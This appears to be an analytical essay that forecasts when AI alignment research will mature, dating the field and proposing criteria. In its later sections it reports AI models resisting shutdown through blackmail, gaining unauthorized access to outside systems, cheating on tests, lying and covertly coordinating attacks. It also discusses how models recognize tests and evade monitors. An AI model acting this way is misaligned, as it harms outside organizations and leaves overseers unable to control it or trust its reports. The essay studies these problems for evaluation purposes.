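The field is much older under a broader definition. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 AI safety articles by American authors from 2019 to 2024, which it estimates is 21 percent of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, compared with 585 at the three conferences in the same years. The American total grew by 66 percent over the period, while the conference count grew 41-fold. Under the broader definition, the field was already large in 2019 and must have begun growing rapidly before then.

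Headcounts go back further, but they are rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 604 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, at 67 organizations. It finds growth of 21 percent a year since 2010, with the fast growth starting around 2020. But that growth rate is based on the assumption that every organization has always had as many researchers as it has now, so the analysis counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. The analysis puts the total for 2015 at about 50, but a reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most.

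That assumption greatly affects any start date estimated from the curve. Extrapolating back from 604 researchers at 21 percent growth a year puts the first researcher in about 1991, nine years before the Singularity Institute was founded. If there were really 30 researchers in 2015, growth has averaged 35 percent a year, and the same calculation gives about 2004.

Literature reviews date the start of alignment research to the mid-2010s. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) found that publication began in earnest around 2015, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) places the field's formalization in the same period. The first review searched for work on "value alignment", though, a phrase hardly anyone used before late 2014, so it could easily have missed earlier research under other names.

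### The date that best matches past fields

The example rule for past fields required at least two independent groups and no break longer than five years. For alignment, that gives 2001, when Yudkowsky was writing about how to make AI friendly and Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin, published separately on the ethical design of AI. Hibbard later listed similar work by several authors from 2003, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2012, with no gap longer than four years. If only organizations count as groups, the date is 2005, when Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. But the founders of genetics and aviation were mostly individuals, so individuals should count here too.

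The entry for alignment would read: "Alignment was founded in 2001, when independent researchers began continuous work on it. The earliest alternative date is 1960 and the latest is 2016. This date excludes the 41 years between 1960 and 2001, when people wrote about the problem only occasionally." Those years make up 62 percent of the time since Wiener's article. Mendel's paper was neglected for a slightly smaller share of genetics' 60 years.

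The strongest alternative to 2001 is 2016. The early geneticists bred plants and the early aviators flew gliders, but alignment researchers in 2001 mostly wrote essays, because nobody had an AI system like the ones they were worried about. A rule that required sustained experiments would leave genetics at 1900 and aviation at 1891, but move alignment from 2001 to about 2016. So we can't use genetics and aviation to decide which rule is better, even though the choice changes alignment's age by 15 years. I expect a funder of experimental work would prefer 2016.

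The other dates suit narrower purposes. For example, a study of how long ideas take to get attention could use 1960, and a quick comparison of many fields could use 2014.

The next table shows how three of these rules affect a forecast. The count of years ends in 1926 for genetics, with the first hybrid-maize company, and in 1936 for aviation, with the DC-3.

| Founding rule | Alignment's age | Years left if it takes as long as genetics | Years left if it takes as long as aviation |
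|---|---|---|---|
| First statement (1866, 1799, 1960) | 66 | −6 | 71 |
| Sustained work (1900, 1891, 2001) | 25 | 1 | 20 |
| Sustained experiments (1900, 1891, about 2016) | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Two famous successes are far too few to give a base rate, so the numbers are only useful for comparing the rules. The two answers differ by 77 years when counted from the first statement, and by 19 years under either of the other rules.

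### Is alignment one field?

The subjects grouped under alignment have quite different histories. In the conference data, adversarial robustness (keeping models reliable when someone deliberately feeds them misleading inputs) was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A single founding date therefore covers a literature whose main subject has changed.

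Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained model produces its outputs. For work on modern deep networks, 2013 is a reasonable founding date. Late that year, groups at New York University (Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus) and Oxford (Karen Simonyan and colleagues) separately published ways to visualize what image-recognition networks respond to. Researchers had been extracting rules from much smaller neural networks since around 1990, so a critic could date the field more than 20 years earlier.

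Evaluating models for dangerous capabilities is much newer. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Apollo Research and a British government institute started similar work later that year. Under the two-group rule, the field dates from 2023. Ordinary AI benchmarks are decades older, but they measure how well a system performs, and only some of the experience with them carries over to testing whether a system could do serious harm.

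The theory of agents is the oldest of the three. Economists had a theory of rational choice by the 1940s, and Hibbard credits Marcus Hutter's 2005 theory of universal AI with significantly advancing the mathematics of rational agents. MIRI's alignment agenda dates from 2014. MIRI renamed it "Agent Foundations" in 2017, after the field had started to include a lot of other work.

| Subject | Founding date | Age | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
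|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2013 | 13 | 657 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 2023 | 3 | 55 |
| Theory of agents | 2005 | 21 | 27 |

The oldest subject has the fewest papers, so a subject's age is a poor guide to how much work people have done on it. These subjects could also mature decades apart. Someone who needs reliable evaluations should forecast evaluations separately, because treating them as part of a 25-year-old field would count 22 years of work that was mostly on other subjects.

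### A forecast from age alone

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that requires no data on past fields. He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random point in the Wall's existence, there was a 50 percent chance that the visit was in the middle half of that time. In that case the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

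The general version works the same way. Something that has lasted *A* years will last at least *t* more only if the fraction of its life already over is *A*/(*A* + *t*) or less. For an observer who arrives at a random moment, that fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Therefore:

chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *A* / (*A* + *t*)

Setting *t* equal to *A* gives 50 percent, so the median remaining time is the same as the age. Applied to alignment's time as an immature field, the rule gives these results:

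| Founding date | Median years left | Chance of an end within 5 years | 95 percent range for years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66 | 7% | 1.7 to 2,574 |
| 2001 | 25 | 17% | 0.6 to 975 |
| 2008 | 18 | 22% | 0.5 to 702 |
| 2014 | 12 | 29% | 0.3 to 468 |
| 2016 | 10 | 33% | 0.3 to 390 |

Under Gott's rule, moving the founding date from 1960 to 2016 makes an end within five years almost five times as likely. The date matters so much because the rule uses no other information. As in Davidson's model, the older the field, the longer the likely wait. Gott's formula is the same as Davidson's with *N* set to 1. With Davidson's central value of 300, the five-year chance would be 1.4 percent for a field founded in 1960 and 1.6 percent for one founded in 2016.

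Alignment's immature period could also end because researchers abandoned the field, or because it split up and its parts joined other fields. The 33 percent covers these outcomes as well as maturity, so the chance of maturity within five years would be lower.

The rule assumes there is nothing special about when someone asks. That is doubtful here, since people ask about alignment's maturity largely because they think AI is close to a turning point.

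The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection to Gott's rule. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagines meeting a woman at her 50th birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-two chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. The rule fails here because we know roughly how long people live. Gott conceded that it also doesn't apply to radioactive decay when the decay rate is known.

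In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) explains where the argument goes wrong. Arriving at a random moment does justify the formula for someone who knows that a thing exists but not how old it is. Once its age is known, the forecast should come from whatever we believe about how long such things last, leaving out durations shorter than that age:

chance of lasting at least *t* more years = share that last beyond *A* + *t* / share that last beyond *A*

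This agrees with Gott's rule only if the share of things that last beyond any given age is inversely proportional to that age. Caves concludes that people should use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

Even a short list of past fields gives a forecaster a time scale, which can change the estimate considerably. In the invented sample of ten fields from the previous section, with abandoned fields censored, a field that is still immature just after year 10 has a 12.5 percent chance of maturing in the next five years. Just after year 20, the chance is 25 percent. Gott's rule gives 33 percent and 20 percent, so it overestimates the younger field's chance and shows the chance falling with age when it should rise.

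## What would show that alignment has matured

A forecast of when alignment will mature also needs an end point, and people in the field disagree about how near it is. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was also encouraged but thought the hardest problem was still unsolved. They disagree about how much good behaviour is enough and which models have to show it, though they don't seem to differ much about how today's models behave.

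### Six tests for a criterion

A maturity criterion for alignment should pass six tests.

1. The forecaster fixes it before seeing the results, including the meaning of words such as "serious". After Claude models hacked into outside companies, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later backed away from that letter, which appears in a list of complaints about the company in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). With a definition written beforehand, nobody would have had to argue about whether to count the incidents.
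2. Outsiders can check it without relying on the developer's judgment or needing its permission to publish.
3. A field can fail it. Before testing starts, someone should be able to describe a result that would count as failure.
4. It applies to past fields in the same form. Otherwise the past durations end at one kind of event and the forecast at another.
5. A model can't meet it merely by being weak. A plane that can't leave the ground never crashes, but nobody would credit its designer with safe flight.
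6. It matches a decision. A company choosing a customer-service chatbot needs different evidence from a government deciding whether to allow superintelligent AI.

### Why "solved" gives no useful date

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the alignment problem by two goals. The first is to avoid losing control to AI systems that act against the intentions of their users and designers and become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is to gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have achieved both goals, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities. In his terms, people have only avoided the problem if they never build such agents, and have handled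 it if they build them but can use them safely only for, say, mathematics.

Nobody can meet this definition without first building superintelligent agents, so it can't help anyone decide whether to build them. Meeting it wouldn't guarantee safety either, because one developer could solve the problem while another developer's AI was already out of control. Carlsmith deliberately sets aside stricter standards such as permanent safety. He is right to do so for the purpose of dating a field, because no observer could ever record the day safety became permanent.

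A complete solution to alignment would give the field's maturity a clear date. *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (Leike, 2022) describes four parts of such a solution: a mathematical theory of what it means for a system to be aligned, a fair process for finding out what people value, methods for training a fully aligned system, and a proof that a given system is aligned. But for a model the size of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, just stating the theorem to be proved would take at least 175 gigabytes. Leike also describes an alternative in which alignment research stays ahead of AI capabilities indefinitely but never finishes. The field would then have to keep staying ahead to remain mature, and it could fall behind.

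Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) set a nearer goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and aligned enough that people can trust it with the work. Carlsmith also cares most about getting safe help with the transition to advanced AI. That suggests the criterion should help developers decide when they can hand most alignment research over to AI systems. The table shows how well five candidate criteria do this.

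| Candidate criterion | When alignment met it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a paradigm | Not yet | Agreement doesn't make a model safe to use |
| Many people use the field's methods | 2022 | Weak models can meet it |
| Developers predict a new model's behaviour before release | Not yet | A correct prediction of bad behaviour would count |
| Testers measure a low rate of serious misbehaviour | Not yet | Models may recognize the tests |
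| Independent reviewers accept a safety argument | 2025 | The argument may depend on the models being weak |

### Agreement and wide use

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has called the field pre-paradigmatic because its experts are still confused about what they are studying and how to approach it. Many who use the term expect the main disagreements to clear up eventually, as they did in Kuhn's mature sciences. One proposed way to measure this is to take results that researchers now regard as progress and find out how many thought so when the results were new.

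However, experiments may not force agreement in alignment as they did in the study of electricity. Rival approaches differ mostly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers could agree on one because it had become fashionable. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, doubts that the field should aim for a single paradigm. He argues that alignment exists to solve a practical problem, so it needs separate accounts of what advanced AI will be like, what good behaviour is, and how to get AI to behave that way. Fixing any of these too early could shut out better ones. Others would rather the field be good at replacing its paradigms than settle on its first. Alignment is arguably also one of the practical fields, like medicine, that Kuhn left out of his account.

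If wide use is the criterion, alignment matured years ago. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. OpenAI made models trained this way its default in January 2022 and released ChatGPT that November, and products that rely on the method now have more than a billion users. By this criterion, alignment took 21 years to mature if it began in 2001, or six if it began in 2016. This answer is defensible because alignment researchers did much of the work on the method, and people who had no part in inventing it use it every day.

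But wide use mostly shows that customers like the products. Leike lists failures in released models: OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, and xAI's Grok 4 called itself MechaHitler. Customers would notice Grok's failure at once but might never notice sabotage hidden in a long piece of code. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, has warned that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the market won't force them to solve it in time. The models of 2022 also couldn't do much damage however badly they behaved.

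### Predicting a model before its release

Engineers can usually say how a bridge or a plane will behave before anyone uses it, so prediction works as a criterion of maturity for past fields. For AI, a developer could seal its predictions about a new model before testing begins, and outsiders could score them afterwards. A fair score would compare them with the simplest forecast, that the new model will behave like the old one. Suppose the old model misbehaved in 20 of 1,000 test scenarios, the developer predicts 8 for the new model, and testers count 5. The developer is off by 3 and the simple forecast by 15, so the developer's error is 80 percent smaller.

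Developers don't do much of this yet. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and criticised the lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. METR also thought Anthropic might have changed its training enough since Opus 4.5 that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. The simplest forecast, that a new model will behave like the previous one, may therefore fail when people most need a good forecast.

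Even perfect predictions of a model's behavior wouldn't make it safe. A developer that correctly forecast sabotage in 5 percent of tasks would understand its model well but still shouldn't release it. Prediction makes more sense as a supplement to a low failure rate.

### Measuring serious misbehaviour

To measure the rate of serious misbehaviour, testers first have to define it. Carlsmith's description of an AI that has "gone rogue" is a good start. Such an AI seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown, misleading people about safety or taking resources without permission.

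Leike considers automated auditing the best measure available, though "very imperfect". One AI system sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate AI system grades the transcript. By this measure, the Claude models from September and November 2025 behaved much better than those from May. One well-known group of failures, including blackmail to avoid being shut down, fell to "essentially 0".

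But that zero covers only the failures testers thought to look for. In the summer of 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures from high-stakes simulations. Models from leading developers secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached whistleblowers.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognizes the test. Let *r* be the share of tests that the model recognizes, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. Let *s* be the share of misbehaviour that the graders catch. Then:

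actual rate = measured rate / ((1 − *r*) × *s*)

Suppose testers run 30,000 scenarios and find no serious misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognized 80 percent of the scenarios as tests and the graders catch half of all misbehaviour, that limit becomes 1 in 1,000. If it recognized 98 percent, the limit is 1 in 100, and if it recognized them all, the tests set no limit. The true rate could be higher than these limits because the model may recognize the most important tests most often. A chance to take over a data centre looks more like a trap than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

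Nobody has a reliable value for *r*. Leike's team studied the inside of its models to estimate how much recognizing tests affects the results. For Opus 4.5, the team removed a dataset that had made the model better at spotting tests, and the final model spotted fewer tests and misbehaved less. Leike concludes that recognition had only a minor effect compared with the real improvement, though he can't speak for other companies' models. METR thought that Anthropic's reliance on artificial scenarios weakened its evidence without an in-depth analysis of recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

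As METR pointed out, Anthropic also never said how often a model would have to misbehave in the measurement for the company to take it as a sign of dangerous goals.

Real incidents are harder to dismiss as staged, but somebody has to find them. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, about 1 per 47,000 transcripts, in which the model had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and when the company checked those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, METR had based some of its confidence about Opus 4.6 on several weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in doesn't contradict that record, because it happened during a test, but it is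 a reason to ask how thoroughly people have searched for incidents before trusting a record without any.

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. If a thousand copies of a model can coordinate, a thousand tasks without a failure are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials without one.

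### A safety argument that reviewers accept

A developer can combine all this evidence into an argument that its models are safe enough and ask outsiders to judge it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but not fully negligible, and METR agreed. If one reviewer's agreement is enough, alignment matured in October 2025, 24 years after 2001.

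Ten months later Anthropic was less confident. It had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. In October, METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

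The reviewers accepted the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. This would pass a criterion that records only whether reviewers agree, even though they agreed mainly because the models were weak.

The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. The company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but a criterion shouldn't depend on a developer's restraint. Giving reviewers more access doesn't automatically help readers. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can see METR's conclusions but can't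 check much of them.

A developer can fail this test, because reviewers sometimes refuse to endorse an argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim. In its review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

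Developers won't be able to argue for much longer that their models are too weak to be dangerous. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged Mythos 5 unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The argument from weakness will therefore get harder to support even if the models' goals don't change.

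### A criterion built from the parts that work

A low measured rate of misbehaviour and acceptance by reviewers are the most useful candidates, and each can make up for some of the other's faults. Combined, they might read:

Alignment will have matured when reviewers who can publish without a developer's permission have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that serious misbehaviour in ordinary use is rarer than a limit set in advance. They must show this for two successive generations of models from at least three developers, and their case must not depend on the models being too weak to do serious harm. The date of maturity is the end of the first year in which all these conditions are met.

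The preset limit should depend on how much work the models do. Suppose AI systems carry out a million research tasks a day. One serious failure per 10,000 tasks would mean 100 a day, too many for people to investigate properly, while one per 10 million would mean one every ten days. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million tasks without a serious failure, or 30 days at this pace. AI developers can collect operating records much faster than airlines can, but the records will leave out any failures that monitoring misses.

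Reviewers can test the monitoring with planted failures. Researchers already train "model organisms", models that misbehave in known ways, to study misalignment safely. If testers who don't know which models have been tampered with catch all 60 of them, their miss rate is probably below 5 percent. This figure may be optimistic, since real misbehaviour may be better hidden, but the test would still be an improvement because most current estimates of *s* are guesses.

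Reviewers can test whether a case depends on the models being weak by removing every claim about what the models can't do and seeing how much of the argument is left. The first of eight main claims in Anthropic's August document is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because the company's assessment didn't find any. A model that was good at hiding its misalignment could pass that assessment, so removing the first claim weakens this one.

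The word "generation" also needs a definition, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 only eight weeks apart. A reasonable rule is that a new generation must be able to do a preset group of tasks that the old one couldn't, and that each generation must be in use for a year. The test requires several developers because people other than a method's inventors should be able to use it reliably. A reader of Leike's 2026 post adds that if closely related models do most of the research, they will make the same subtle mistakes and no independent group will notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent for a joint test, since it assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

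Alignment doesn't meet this criterion in December 2026. No developer has agreed on a limit with a reviewer, and METR's most recent verdict on misalignment depends mainly on weak capabilities. In a table of past fields, alignment would be a censored case, at more than 25 years from 2001 or more than 10 from 2016.

### Trying it on aviation and software

If "failure" replaces "misbehaviour", aviation meets the criterion in 1956, 65 years after 1891. It meets the five-year limit on passenger deaths in the same year. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a US government agency, investigated crashes and published the figures. Airlines were flying both prewar designs and the larger pressurized planes that followed, and Douglas, Lockheed and Boeing had each built both kinds. Airlines also flew at night and in bad weather, so the record didn't depend on easy conditions. If a forecaster counts jets as the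 second generation, the date is later. Jets entered US domestic service in December 1958, so five full years of records would end in 1963 at the earliest, 72 years after 1891.

Jets are a good argument for requiring a second generation. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Early in 1954, two Comets broke up in the air because repeated pressurization had weakened the metal of their cabins. Propeller planes had shown little sign of this problem because they mostly flew lower, which put less strain on their cabins.

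Software engineering as a whole can't be given a maturity date because most teams never counted their failures, so it is another censored case, at more than 58 years since the 1968 conference. Flight-control software is easier to date. Airbus put an airliner with fully computerized controls into service in 1988, and Boeing did so in 1995. If the criterion requires two makers instead of three, the earliest possible date is 2012, a year after Boeing's next such airliner began carrying passengers. But in 2018 and 2019, faulty control software on a different Boeing model, the 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A forecaster should keep the date when a field first met the criterion and record any later lapse beside it.

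A forecaster who needs a larger sample can instead date past fields by routine use. A measured and independently checked failure rate usually comes later, so the forecaster can treat the forecast as a minimum.

### Objections

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game the benchmark. Companies' safety claims are also too imprecise to confirm or refute, so she wants investigators to focus on producing and publishing more evidence. She is probably right that nobody could apply the proposed criterion today, but writing it down now shows which evidence to collect,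 such as the number of tasks behind each count of incidents and the share of planted failures that monitors catch. If that evidence reveals a mistake in the criterion's wording, the forecaster can openly revise the wording and date every field again.

The standard for mature alignment may keep moving as models improve. Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way. Reviewers could declare alignment mature only for models up to a stated level of ability and test again above it, as aviation had to do with jets. This would work less well for AI than for planes. Anyone can see that a plane has jet engines, but Anthropic warns that a model's relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and developers might not notice that they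 had left the tested range. It would be safer to let the mature status expire whenever reviewers can't put an upper limit on what a new model can do.

A low failure rate is also little reassurance if a single failure could be irreversible. Suppose each task has a one in a billion chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and AI systems do a billion tasks a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe within the year is 63 percent. Keeping that chance to 1 percent would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion tasks. Showing that rate by testing would require 300 billion tasks without a catastrophe, or 300 years at the same pace.

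No criterion based on counting failures can get around this. How much it matters depends on whether people will get second chances. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, finds alignment easier than expected because people can get it wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from it. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to learn from failures. Stuart Russell thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky or Russell should treat the proposed criterion as necessary but not sufficient. They could also require strict limits on what any one system can reach or control, to reduce the damage from failures that testing missed.

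Finally, many uses don't need anything this demanding. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" despite its title. If a person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, a record of satisfied users may be enough. An AI system might be safe for proving theorems and unsafe for running a company's computer security, which is roughly what Carlsmith means by handling the problem. A forecaster can therefore give alignment several maturity dates, one for each use, as long as each forecast is based on comparable uses. Counting from 2016, training on human feedback took six years to reach customers, but that is very weak evidence of how long it will take before developers can safely leave alignment research to their models.
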